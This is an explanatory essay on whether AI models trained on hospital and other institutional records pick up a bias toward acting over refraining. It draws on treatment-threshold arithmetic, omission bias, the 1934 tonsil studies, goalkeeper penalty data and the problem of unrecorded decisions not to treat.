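# AI Trained on Institutional Records and the Bias Toward Acting

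## Acting, refraining and learning from past decisions

Hospitals, courts, police forces, universities and insurers keep records of the cases they handle, and developers train AI models on those records to recommend what to do in new cases. The records usually contain more about what an institution did than about what it chose not to do. Institutions may also have what psychologists call an *action bias*, a tendency to act when refraining would have the better expected result. Medical writers also use the term *commission bias*. Acting means starting, ordering or imposing something, such as a drug, a scan or a jail term. Refraining means not starting, waiting, or stopping what is under way. Most of the evidence on whether a model trained on institutional records picks up an action bias, and whether further training can remove it, comes from medicine.

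Suppose an 82-year-old woman is admitted to hospital after a fall. She takes ten medicines, including a sleeping tablet, two blood pressure drugs and a stomach-acid drug that an earlier doctor started without recording why. The ward doctor asks a model trained on the hospital's past prescribing what to do next. The model could propose adding an eleventh drug for her dizziness, continuing the ten she already takes, or stopping the sleeping tablet, which may have caused the fall.

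Researchers call taking five or more medicines *polypharmacy* and taking ten or more *hyper-polypharmacy*. *The prevalence of polypharmacy and hyper-polypharmacy among middle-aged vs. older patients* cites a rise in hyper-polypharmacy in the United Kingdom from 1.7% to 5.8% of patients. In a nationwide cohort of nearly three million older adults, *The association between continuous polypharmacy and hospitalization, emergency department visits, and death* found that 31.2% of people with hyper-polypharmacy went into hospital during the observation period, compared with 17.0% of people without polypharmacy. Sicker people take more medicines and would go into hospital more often even if every medicine helped, so these figures alone don't give a ward doctor reason to stop any of them. Statisticians call this problem *confounding by indication*, meaning that the reason for a decision also affects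 the outcome.

### What the record contains

Each case in an institutional record has three parts that matter for training a model: the situation, the decision and the outcome. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of prescribing built from MIMIC-IV, a public database of critical-care records. The situation is the patient's age, sex, medical history, allergies and home medicines, followed by a time-stamped list of laboratory results, procedures, radiology reports and earlier prescriptions. The decision is the set of orders a clinician issued at one moment, each with a drug, a dose and a route. Outcomes, such as the next morning's potassium level or a death on the ward, come later on the same timeline.

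Refraining is harder to find in these records. An order for a drug leaves a timed entry, but a doctor who considers a drug and decides against it may leave none. Researchers can widen this gap when they prepare the data. Chen and colleagues kept a moment only if a clinician had started a drug, or substantially changed one, in response to events in the hospital. They dropped moments with only continued home medicines and routine orders because, they said, these carry "little decision value". That is reasonable in a test of how well models choose drugs, and the test does penalise choosing too many, because each question mixes five wrong drugs in with the right ones. But the right answer to each of the 1,547 questions is a list of one to eighteen medicines, so it is never to prescribe nothing or to stop a drug.

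### Not starting, waiting and stopping

The simplest form of refraining is not starting a treatment. The doctor prescribes nothing for the dizziness, and the woman goes home on the medicines she was already taking. Waiting is a decision not to act yet, with a plan to look again. Surgeons may monitor a small aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen, for years before operating. Waiting exposes the doctor to a kind of bad luck that operating does not. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, describe a study in which physicians who had a patient die during such monitoring chose earlier surgery for later patients, even where that went against the guidelines.

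Stopping a medicine is a hard case because it results in less treatment but requires someone to make a deliberate change. *Deprescribing* is the planned, supervised reduction or stopping of a medicine that may no longer help or may cause harm. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* lists the steps: finding the candidate drugs, weighing each one's benefits against its harms, deciding which to withdraw first, agreeing a plan with the patient, tapering the dose where necessary, watching for withdrawal effects or returning symptoms, and documenting the decision for everyone else who treats the patient. The review notes that this is harder when the original reason for a drug is unclear or another prescriber started it. Both are true of the woman's stomach-acid drug. Leaving it on her list takes no work, and *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older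 Adults* describes strong "prescriber inertia" as a common obstacle to deprescribing.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. It usually discourages treatment, as when a doctor does not start a drug for fear of its side effects. But when a patient is already taking the drug, stopping it is the act that might cause harm, so omission bias favours continuing. *Status quo bias*, the tendency to leave the present arrangement as it is, also favours continuing. A doctor can therefore over-treat the 82-year-old without any preference for acting, and a model that learns from that doctor can do the same.

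*PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that makes stopping a drug an explicit option. At each visit, it recommends which drugs to maintain, add or discontinue for outpatients with Parkinson's disease. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the recommended drugs and those the doctor prescribed, was 80.84 out of 100 on the records of a Korean hospital. Copying the drug list from the previous visit scored almost as high, at 80.06.

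Huh and colleagues also made keeping the current drugs the default. Their system adds a drug only on a high-confidence signal from similar patients, and removes one only on definitive negative evidence, such as an adverse effect or a contraindication in the patient's current notes. This default is sensible for Parkinson's disease, which does not go away. It is less sensible for a patient on ten medicines that several doctors started over twenty years, because a drug that is merely no longer needed causes no documented adverse effect and would stay on the list.

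### When treatment is too much

Ten medicines may still be the right number for the woman. Judging whether an institution acts too much requires a standard that does not come from its own habits. In medicine, the usual standard is the *treatment threshold*, the probability of disease above which treating has a better expected result than not treating.

The idea goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, whose model *The threshold model revisited* sets out in full. A doctor does not know whether a patient has a disease and must decide whether to treat. Four results are possible: treated and sick, treated and well, untreated and sick, untreated and well. Give them the values U₁, U₂, U₃ and U₄, and let p be the probability of disease. Treating is then worth pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ on average, and not treating is worth pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Now write B for U₁ − U₃, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease,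 and H for U₄ − U₂, the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treating is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is to say when

p > H / (B + H).

With B = 10 and H = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so B = 50 and H = 10 would give the same threshold.

Suppose a hospital facing this disease treats everyone whose chance of being ill is above 5%. Consider a hundred of its patients who each have a 10% chance. Treatment benefits the ten sick patients by 10 units each, 100 in all, and harms the ninety well ones by 2 units each, 180 in all. Leaving all hundred untreated would have been better by 80 units. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a 5% threshold is correct only if leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. In this example it is five times worse,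 so the hospital should not be treating patients whose chance of being ill is between 5% and 17%.

A model that faithfully imitates the hospital will learn the 5% threshold, because the records include who was treated and who was not, but not B or H. If the developer then tests the model against further decisions from the same hospital, it will score very well. A better model, one that treated only above 17%, would be scored as wrong on every patient between 5% and 17%.

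The formula also applies to drugs a patient is already taking, once it includes any harm that stopping may cause, such as a rebound of symptoms. If withdrawal does half a unit of harm whether or not the patient still has the disease, the threshold for continuing falls from 2/12 to 1.5/12, or 12.5%. Doctors therefore have some reason to continue a drug they would not start today, though in this example the reason is weak.

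*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether doctors behave as if they had thresholds. It gave 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and acute myeloid leukaemia. As the ratio of benefit to harm fell, fewer of them chose to treat, as the model predicts. The version that best fitted their answers combined the calculation above with anticipated regret, both at failing to help and at harming someone unnecessarily. A doctor who dreads missing a case more than treating someone needlessly will have a lower threshold than the formula gives, which is one way for a hospital to arrive at 5%. The sample was small and the participants were not treating real patients, so the survey supports the threshold only as a rough description of practice.

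A low treatment threshold can be justified. For suspected tuberculosis, Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of treatment is about 36 times the harm, which puts the threshold near 2.7%. Most patients treated at that probability do not have tuberculosis, but the formula still favors treating them. Djulbegovic and colleagues find this hard to accept as rational. They argue that the expected-value model has over-treatment built into it, since regulators approve drugs whose benefits exceed their harms and doctors think of most tests as harmless. Part of this objection is about what counts as harm. If unnecessary treatment wastes money and clinic time, including those harms raises the threshold. When regret was also included in the calculation, the tuberculosis threshold rose to somewhere between 20% and 60%. A model that copied doctors who used such a threshold would treat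 too little by the expected-value standard, so bias can also run toward inaction.

### Three things a model can learn to do

A developer with a hospital's records can train a model to copy doctors' decisions. This method, called *imitation learning*, adjusts the model to give the highest possible probability to the decision the doctors recorded in each situation. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, did this with an open-source language model and an earlier release of the MIMIC data. Without such training, most of the language models they tried recommended far too many drugs, though one, ChatGLM, recommended almost none. A 2023 version of GPT-4 recommended about 86 medicines per patient, and one of the LLaMA models recommended nearly every drug on the list. The trained model recommended 23.66, against 22.93 in the records. Training on records therefore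 greatly reduced over-recommendation in this study, but Zhao and colleagues measured excess as distance from the doctors' own count. If four of the 22.93 drugs did the patient no good, recommending all four would not count as excess. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) also gives higher scores to models that agree more closely with the recorded combination of drugs.

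The developer can instead train the model to predict outcomes, such as the probability that the woman falls again within a month, or p in the threshold formula. Someone still has to supply B and H to turn the prediction into a recommendation. Separating prediction from recommendation is attractive because a hospital that treats at 5% may still hold the data for an accurate estimate of p. However, the outcomes in the record followed from the hospital's decisions, and some exist only for patients on whom it acted. For example, only people who had a biopsy have a biopsy result. This problem is known as *selective labels*.

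The developer can instead train a model to maximise a reward. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Each step has a state (the patient's condition), an action (the prescription), a reward (a number the developer assigns to what happens) and a next state. The model learns a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. In the *offline* version, the model learns from a fixed set of past data without trying any actions itself. The pattern of decisions that produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*.

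In principle, such a model can make better decisions than the doctors it learns from. If enough patients like the 82-year-old stopped taking sleeping tablets and fell less often, the model can favour stopping even though most doctors kept prescribing them. This requires *overlap*, meaning that similar patients in the data received each of the options. Where hardly anyone stopped, the estimated value of stopping is largely guesswork. "Conservative" methods penalise decisions that are rare in the data, so in this case they can favour continuing the tablets.

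Developers train large language models first on vast amounts of text and then, as *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes, refine them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some developers also train models on an institution's own notes. ClinicalBERT, the subject of *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), learned from hospital discharge summaries and clinical notes, and so from the way one hospital's clinicians write about patients. A general model's training text includes both guidelines against over-treatment and accounts of it. Its recommendations depend on the mixture, and on whether the raters prefer an answer that proposes a test to one that proposes waiting.

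### The argument in four premises

In July 2025 Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, stated the general worry that clinical language models may inherit the cognitive biases of the people they learn from. Applied to acting and refraining, it becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Institutions act more than they should.
2. Their records under-represent refraining.
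3. Training on those records passes the pattern on to the model.
4. The usual safeguards do not remove it.

If all four hold, a model will not learn proper restraint just by learning from the record, and will need separate evidence or training to learn it.

Whether institutions act too much depends on the institution and the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that patients in the United States receive only 55% of the services they need, while more than 30% of care is inappropriate, so the same health system does both too much and too little. Doctors who review older patients' medicines therefore use two checklists. As *Polypharmacy in Older Adults* explains, STOPP identifies drugs likely to do harm and START identifies useful drugs that prescribers commonly leave out. A review of the 82-year-old's medicines might well remove three and add one.

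The under-recording of refraining matters more for models meant to improve on an institution's decisions than for models that copy them. A model that copies an over-acting hospital will over-act even if the hospital has recorded every decision, including the decisions to do nothing. Improving on the hospital's decisions requires data on what happened to patients whom the doctors left alone, and this data is missing when those decisions go unrecorded.

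Some evidence already suggests that training transmits bias in general. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested language models that extract social facts from clinical notes and found that they inferred drug use from mentions of smoking or alcohol, an error clinicians also make. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports a *NEJM AI* study in which models' biases were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors. Neither finding is enough for the argument, which needs evidence of a bias specifically toward doing more.

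The common safeguards are human ratings, conservative learning methods, tests of agreement with recorded decisions, and a doctor who reviews the output. Testing for agreement fails in the 5% example, where it rewards the error it should catch. The reviewing doctor is a better check, but a weaker one if she learned to prescribe in the hospital whose records trained the model.

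## Whether people and institutions favour action

Psychologists and doctors have collected evidence since the 1930s on whether people act more than they should, and some of it suggests the opposite. People often prefer to do nothing, and often prefer to keep what they have. A careless experimenter can mistake one preference for the other.

The three biases can lead to different decisions about a course of antibiotics. Suppose a patient has taken the drug for a week, and the arguments for and against a second week are evenly balanced. In hospital A, the drug continues until a doctor cancels it. In hospital B, the order lapses after seven days unless a doctor renews it. A doctor with omission bias does nothing in either hospital, so the patient stays on the drug in A and stops taking it in B. A doctor with status quo bias keeps the patient on the drug in both, which means renewing the order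 in B. A doctor with action bias cancels the drug in A and renews it in B. Someone who watched doctors only in hospital A could not tell omission bias from status quo bias, because both keep the patient on the drug.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a 1992 experiment in which Ritov and Baron told people that keeping the status quo required an act and giving it up required none. People favoured giving it up. Much of the apparent attachment to the status quo was therefore reluctance to act, though the 1994 experiments also found some attachment to the status quo itself.

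People can be strongly reluctant to act. In an earlier study, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They then asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate their own child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would save lives, but most people answered well below 9, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 on average.

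In *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) note that other researchers have criticised the vaccination studies, but they cite a meta-analysis that found strong omission bias overall. They report that people generally approve of action more than inaction, and suggest that this preference reverses when harm is possible. Harm is possible in almost every medical decision, so a psychologist who knew only these experiments might expect doctors to do too little.

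### The tonsil examinations

The best-known evidence that doctors do too much comes from the American Child Health Association's *Physical defects* (1934), a study of New York schoolchildren funded by the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company. Of 1,000 children aged about eleven, 611 had already had their tonsils out. The association sent the other 389 to doctors, who recommended surgery for 174. It then sent the children not recommended for surgery to different doctors, and repeated this once more with those who were still not recommended for it. According to Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen*, a German teaching page, the doctors did not know the results of the earlier examinations.

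| Examination | Children examined | Recommended for surgery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% |

Only 65 of the original 1,000 children still had their tonsils and no recommendation to remove them. Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011) quotes John Wennberg, who spent his career studying regional differences in surgery, as saying that further rounds of examination would have led to recommendations of surgery for nearly all of the 65. Harry Bakwin, a New York paediatrician, drew new attention to the study in 1945 when he attacked medical fads. Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel* reported that he thought most tonsil removals useless and blamed them for some 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses.

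The three rounds of examinations are weak evidence of a bias toward tonsillectomy, though Bakwin may well have been right about the operation. Suppose the doctors had no preference for surgery and no ability to judge tonsils, and each tossed a coin that came up "operate" 45% of the time. A child's chance of escaping all three rounds would be 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, so about 83% of the children would be selected for surgery. The doctors selected the same share, 324 of 389.

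Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*. As Bland and Altman (1994), in *Some examples of regression towards the mean*, explain, a group chosen for extreme scores on one measurement will on average score closer to the middle on another, and the weaker the correlation between the two measurements, the larger the shift. Had the doctors agreed well about which tonsils were diseased, the share recommended for surgery would have dropped sharply after the first round. It stayed level, which suggests that they hardly agreed at all. (With only 116 children in the last round, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest fall.)

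The association re-examined only the children whom doctors had passed over. If it had also sent the 174 children chosen in the first round to new doctors, the coin would have cleared about 96 of them, and people might now cite the study as proof that doctors are too reluctant to operate. The design does show that an institution can over-treat even if none of its doctors are biased. This can happen when their judgment is unreliable and a "no" leads to another opinion but a "yes" leads to surgery.

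### Decisions about patients on paper

Half a century later, Ayanian and Berwick tried to replicate the finding with paediatricians in *Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991). They wrote case scenarios for three decisions: whether to put drainage tubes in a child's eardrums, whether to order an X-ray, and whether to send the child to an emergency room. One group of doctors rated how likely they were to act. Ayanian and Berwick then gave other doctors the cases in which the first group had been least likely to act. These doctors were more inclined than the first group to act on ear tubes (p = 0.004) and, less clearly, on X-rays (p = 0.076, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Doctors who received the cases in which the first group had been most likely to act were neither more nor less likely to act than the first group.

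Testing both low and high cases improves greatly on the tonsil study. If the doctors were merely inconsistent, the low cases should have moved up and the high cases down. Only the low cases moved, and Ayanian and Berwick concluded that the doctors appeared to have a bias toward action in those cases.

Regression could still produce this pattern if the ratings were lopsided. Let m be the average rating across all cases, x the first group's rating of one case, and r the correlation between the two groups. If both groups spread their ratings equally widely, the second group's expected rating is

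m + r(x − m).

With m = 50 and r = 0.8, a case rated 10 rises to 18 and a case rated 90 falls to 82, so both shift by 8 points. But if the doctors were inclined to act in most cases, so that m = 70, a case rated 10 rises by 12 points and a case rated 90 falls by only 4, a drop that a small survey could easily miss. The 1991 result is therefore moderate evidence of action bias in ear-tube decisions and weaker evidence of it in X-ray decisions.

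*Unexplained complaints in primary care* (Kiderman, Ilan and colleagues, 2013) used five real cases from family practice in which doctors had no diagnosis, the symptoms were odd and nothing seemed urgent. One patient was a 69-year-old woman with a month of nausea and normal test results. Another was a 57-year-old man who felt a coating over his mouth and tongue. The researchers sent written versions of the cases to 130 primary care doctors in Israel, and 100 replied.

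The doctors proposed an average of 22 different diagnoses per case. Even so, 87% chose to test, refer or prescribe, and 13% chose follow-up alone. For the woman with nausea, 75% wanted tests, 44% wanted to try a treatment and 2% wanted only to see her again. The doctors were also more confident in their plans than in their diagnoses (5.6 versus 4.3 on a ten-point scale). All five real patients had recovered without any specific treatment.

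These figures establish that doctors strongly prefer doing something about an unexplained complaint, but they can't establish that doctors are wrong to do so. The researchers picked cases that had seemed harmless, and the doctors who answered could not know how those cases would end. A doctor can also be unsure what is wrong but quite sure that a blood test is the right next step. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, testing is the correct choice whenever the probability of disease is too high to dismiss but too low to justify treatment. Kiderman and colleagues did not estimate whether their five cases fell in that range.

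The survey's definition of action was also broad. One treatment doctors proposed for the nausea was to stop the woman's blood pressure drugs. The researchers counted this as acting, though it may have been the most restrained suggestion anyone made.

### When doctors leave things alone

Aberegg, Haponik and Terry looked for the opposite bias, toward inaction, in *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005). They wrote several cases in two versions that differed only in whether the doctor could keep the status quo by doing nothing. They randomly assigned each of 500 American lung specialists one version or the other, and 125 replied.

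In a case about investigating a possible clot in the lung, 71% chose the worse option when that meant leaving things as they were, compared with 53% when it did not. In a case about septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, the figures were 50% and 29%. In a case about tube feeding, there was almost no difference, with 54% and 50%.

This is a better test of bias than the survey of unexplained complaints. The researchers decided in advance which option was worse, and they assigned the versions at random, so a difference in the patients cannot explain the result. The evidence is still not overwhelming, because three-quarters of the specialists did not reply and only the septic shock result (p = 0.016) remains significant, barely, after a standard correction for making three comparisons. The design also combined doing nothing with keeping the status quo, so it is unclear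 which of the two attracted the doctors.

Doctors thus seem to favour acting in some situations and leaving things alone in others. One explanation is *norm theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. People react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows something abnormal, because they can easily imagine what would normally have happened. In a classic experiment, people expected an investor who lost money after moving it to another company to feel more regret than one who lost the same amount by leaving his money where it was. As Feldman and colleagues report, Zeelenberg and others showed in 2002 that this can reverse. When a recent loss led people to expect the decision-maker to respond, doing nothing caused more regret.

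On this account, people avoid what they would regret, which depends on what is normal for someone in their role. The surgeons in the previous section who operated earlier after losing a patient during monitoring fit the pattern, since doing something is normal after a death. It is also normal for a family doctor seeing a patient with a new complaint, but not for a specialist whose patient already has a treatment plan.

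The favourite illustration comes from football, where Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. *Goalkeeper Science* (Thompson, 2008) reports that the goalkeepers dived left or right 94% of the time. Yet they saved 33.3% of kicks when they stayed in the centre, 14.2% when they dived left and 12.6% when they dived right, according to *The art of the save for goalie and investor*, from Americans for Ben-Gurion University. Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that diving is the norm, so a keeper who stands still and concedes feels worse than one who dives and concedes. The Psychologist reports that when they surveyed goalkeepers, only 15 said their position would affect how bad they felt about letting in a penalty, and 11 of these would have felt worse for staying in the centre.

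The goalkeepers may not have been making a mistake. *Should I stay or should I go?*, which adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga, objects that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated the kicker's aim as fixed. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would aim for the corners and standing still would lose its advantage. Taking this into account, the paper finds that goalkeepers on average came remarkably close to their best strategy.

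In such a game a keeper should do about equally well whether he dives or stays put, so the gap between 33.3% and 13% still looks odd. But keepers stayed put for only about 17 of the 286 kicks, so the 33.3% is about six saves. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, re-examined the question and concluded that diving "is not a sub-optimal action for goalkeepers". An online atlas of replications lists the outcome for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* as mixed. The original study shows that goalkeepers have a strong norm of diving, but it is poor evidence that the norm leads them to make fewer saves.

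Norm theory also has a weakness, because researchers can stretch "normal" to fit almost any result. Whether doctors act or not, researchers can say afterwards that the doctors followed the norm. Feldman and colleagues concede that the original theory never explained why inaction should be normal for the investors, and that researchers still need to say at what point something becomes normal. The theory makes real predictions only when someone measures the norm separately from the choice.

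Some professional norms are explicit enough to use in this way. Medical students learn that missing a disease is worse than suspecting one in a healthy person. Criminal courts work from the reverse principle, that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Norm theory would therefore predict more over-acting by doctors than by juries, and applying a finding about doctors to courts would require separate evidence.

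### Payment, lawsuits and patients

Institutions also give people reasons to act that have nothing to do with regret. A surgeon paid per operation earns nothing by advising a patient to wait. The available evidence is indirect. Wennberg compared towns in Vermont, and according to Dartmouth Medicine, one implication of his early work was that in towns with many surgeons, the extra surgeons might be doing more harm than good. Fees would explain why more surgeons meant more surgery, but so would the fact that more surgeons have time to see more borderline patients. To isolate the effect of payment, a researcher would have to compare similar doctors who are paid in different ways.

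Legal liability can encourage either action or inaction. Baron and Ritov point out that American law held drug companies liable for deaths from a well-made compulsory vaccine but not for deaths from failing to produce one, which rewards inaction. An individual doctor may face the opposite incentive. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred to do harm by omission, partly because an omission leaves less evidence of wrongdoing. The preference weakened when the omission left clear evidence. A missed tumour leaves such evidence when it eventually shows up on a dated scan, while a needless scan rarely leaves comparable evidence of a mistake. Fear of lawsuits could therefore plausibly lead to extra testing, though none of these experiments measured this effect in doctors.

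Patients may also expect treatment. The Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy* suggests that patient demand, along with doctors' opinions and clinical inertia, helps explain why children's tonsillectomy rates are much higher in some areas than in others. This is an interpretation of the differences between areas.

The survey of unexplained complaints provides a rough check on all three causes. Doctors filling in a questionnaire earn no fee for ordering a scan, and hypothetical patients can't sue or ask for a prescription. The doctors still chose action 87% of the time. Kiderman and colleagues also report the same inclination in doctors born in Israel and in immigrants. Payment, lawsuits and patient demand therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless they form habits in doctors that also affect their answers to a questionnaire.

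### Why treatments accumulate

Over many years of caring for a single patient, a bias toward starting treatment and a bias against stopping it reinforce each other rather than cancel out, because they apply at different moments. The norm is to respond to a new symptom but leave a drug already on the patient's list in place. Baron and Ritov give an extreme example: many people will not end life-sustaining treatment even though they would not have started it in an otherwise identical case.

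A little arithmetic shows how the two biases combine. Suppose doctors start a new long-term drugs for a patient each year, and stop each existing drug with probability q in any year. The list grows until stopping balances starting, when aN = qN would be the wrong condition to write, since new drugs do not depend on the length of the list; the right one is a = qN, which gives

N = a / q.

If a patient starts one new drug a year and each drug has a 10% chance of being stopped each year, the patient's list levels off at 10 drugs. If doctors start 20% too many drugs, it levels off at 12. If they instead stop drugs half as often as they should, it levels off at 20. With both errors it levels off at 24, because their effects multiply. Few patients live long enough on long-term drugs to reach these levels, but after twenty years a patient whose doctors make neither error takes about 9 drugs, and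 one whose doctors make both takes about 15.

The 82-year-old woman's ten medicines could have built up in this way without any of her doctors making a large mistake.

The wording of a choice may also affect which option people favour. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments on failing investments, where it is often unclear whether investing more or pulling out counts as the action. Participants felt pressure to act and leaned toward whichever option the experimenters had labelled as acting. If doctors behave similarly, they might be more willing to withdraw a drug when withdrawal is presented as a treatment in its own right. This is only a possibility, because the experiments did not involve decisions about medicines.

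### High rates and underuse

A high rate of treatment does not prove that anyone is biased. In Waterbury, Vermont, 20% of children had had their tonsils removed by the age of 15. In neighbouring Stowe, Mahar recounts, the figure was 70%. Wennberg found the two communities very similar, so both rates could hardly be right, but he could not tell from the percentages alone whether Stowe's doctors were operating too often or Waterbury's too rarely.

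In *What Is Unnecessary Surgery*, Pauly proposes judging surgery by its value to the informed patient rather than by surgery rates. Surgery is worth having if a patient with current medical knowledge would find that its benefits exceed its costs, according to the patient's own preferences rather than the doctor's. Two patients whose tonsils are in the same condition could then rightly make different choices. The treatment threshold likewise varies between patients.

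Doctors can also over-treat because they are mistaken about the facts. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* attributes the old enthusiasm for the operation partly to "focus theory", which held that an infected site such as the tonsils could cause disease elsewhere in the body. A doctor who believed this would have overestimated the benefit of surgery and operated too often, even without any preference for acting. This is consistent with the first premise, which is only that institutions act more than they should, whether or not the cause is psychological.

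Underuse is a more serious problem for the premise. A British study followed more than 1.6 million children from 2005 to 2016 and compared their tonsil operations with the guidelines, which reserve surgery for children with frequent sore throats, such as seven or more in a year. According to The Healthy's *Nearly 90% of Kids Who Have This Surgery Don't Actually Need It*, the results suggest that seven out of eight children who had the operation did not benefit. But Tom Marshall, one of the researchers, said that of the severely affected children, "only a tiny minority ever have their tonsils out". A hospital could make both errors, operating on many children unnecessarily and missing many who needed surgery, while its total number of operations looked reasonable.

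For tonsil removal, then, the premise holds for children with few sore throats but not for those with many. For a drug that a patient already takes, comparing prescribing rates would settle little. A trial in which some patients stop the drug and others continue is a more direct check.

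## What records leave out when nothing is done

To learn whether a drug is worth continuing, a hospital could try comparing patients who stopped it during ordinary care with those who stayed on it, instead of running a trial. This would work only if the staff could find enough patients who had stopped and knew why they did.

### The ambiguous blank

Three men with high cholesterol might have no order for a statin, a drug that lowers it, for different reasons. The first man discussed the drug with his doctor, and they decided against it. The second man's doctor was busy treating his broken wrist and never thought about cholesterol. The third man missed his appointment. All three look the same in the prescribing data, but only in the first case did anyone choose not to treat. A researcher who counts all three as "untreated" will be mixing deliberate decisions with oversights and missed appointments.

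The first man's doctor may have noted the conversation, but a decision not to prescribe takes effect whether or not anyone writes it down.

A blank in the record also has no date. Follow-up of a treated patient starts on the day of the order, but there is no day on which the second man's doctor failed to think about cholesterol. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, therefore ask developers to build a model around a single decision at a fixed moment. Their example is patients in hospital with heart failure whose kidneys begin to fail. The decision period starts at the first blood test in which creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is more than 0.3 milligrams per decilitre above its level on admission. Whatever the doctor does over the next 48 hours about the dose of diuretics, the drugs that drain excess fluid, counts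 as a choice, even if the doctor does nothing.

This solves the problem of dating, but a doctor who read the blood test and left the dose alone still looks the same as one who never opened it. Gutman and colleagues also sorted the choices into only two groups, with a lower dose in one and an unchanged or higher dose in the other. They concede that keeping a dose and raising it are different treatments, and they plan an analysis with three options. With only two groups, the model cannot recommend keeping the dose over raising it.

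In intensive care, an unrecorded decision to withhold treatment can affect how researchers should classify a death. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people who were comatose after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 564 died when several organs failed or the heart stopped again. Elmer and colleagues did not assume these patients had been beyond help, because their doctors might have chosen not to offer dialysis or mechanical heart support, and the data did not include such choices.

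### When almost everyone gets the treatment

Even a perfectly kept record can contain too few cases in which people chose not to act. Statisticians write the overlap condition as p(T = t | X = x) > 0, which means that a patient with any characteristics x must have a chance above zero of receiving each treatment t. They call this chance the *propensity score*.

A chance of going untreated that is just above zero meets the definition but is of little practical use. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 980 of its 1,000 patients with some condition, and the true death rate without the drug is 10%. Two deaths among the other 20 patients would be typical. But there is about a 12% chance of no deaths, which would make going without the drug look perfectly safe, and about a 13% chance of four or more, which would make it look at least twice as dangerous as it is. A common statistical correction weights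 each patient by one divided by the chance of the treatment they received. Each of the 20 then counts as 50 people, which also magnifies any random variation in their outcomes.

Clear guidelines make these gaps in the records worse. As Gutman and colleagues explain, when doctors follow a guideline, nearly everyone with certain characteristics gets the same treatment, so there is no data on how such people respond to anything else. To check for this, they suggest training a second model to predict which treatment each patient received. A perfect score, usually a good result in machine learning, here suggests that similar patients never received different treatments. A hospital whose doctors' choices are the easiest to predict may therefore have the least data for finding better ones.

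Gutman and colleagues chose the diuretic decision partly because no clear guideline governs it. Either option was reasonably likely in 461 of the 530 hospital stays in their test data, those with propensity scores from 0.21 to 0.9. For the other 69, they propose that the model make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, partly because doctors don't need a model's advice about patients whom they all treat the same way.

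Staying out of cases where doctors agree is sensible if the doctors are right. But if an entire profession over-treats some group of patients, its agreement needs checking, and a model that stays out of those cases does not reduce the over-treatment. Many offline reinforcement learning methods penalize rare decisions, which can have much the same result.

### Why patients stop

Suppose the hospital does find its patients who stopped. Of 1,000 people on a drug, 980 continue and 98 of them die within the year. Twenty stop. Ten stop because they are dying and their doctors see no point in more tablets, and nine of them die within the year. The other ten simply choose to stop, and one of them dies.

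| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 980 | 98 | 10% |
| Stopped because they were dying | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Stopped by choice | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Everyone who stopped | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Patients who stopped the drug by choice died at the same rate as those who continued, so nothing in the example suggests that the drug was keeping anyone alive. But if the record includes the decision and the outcome without the reason for stopping, an analyst has only the first and last rows, and stopping the drug appears to multiply the risk of death by five.

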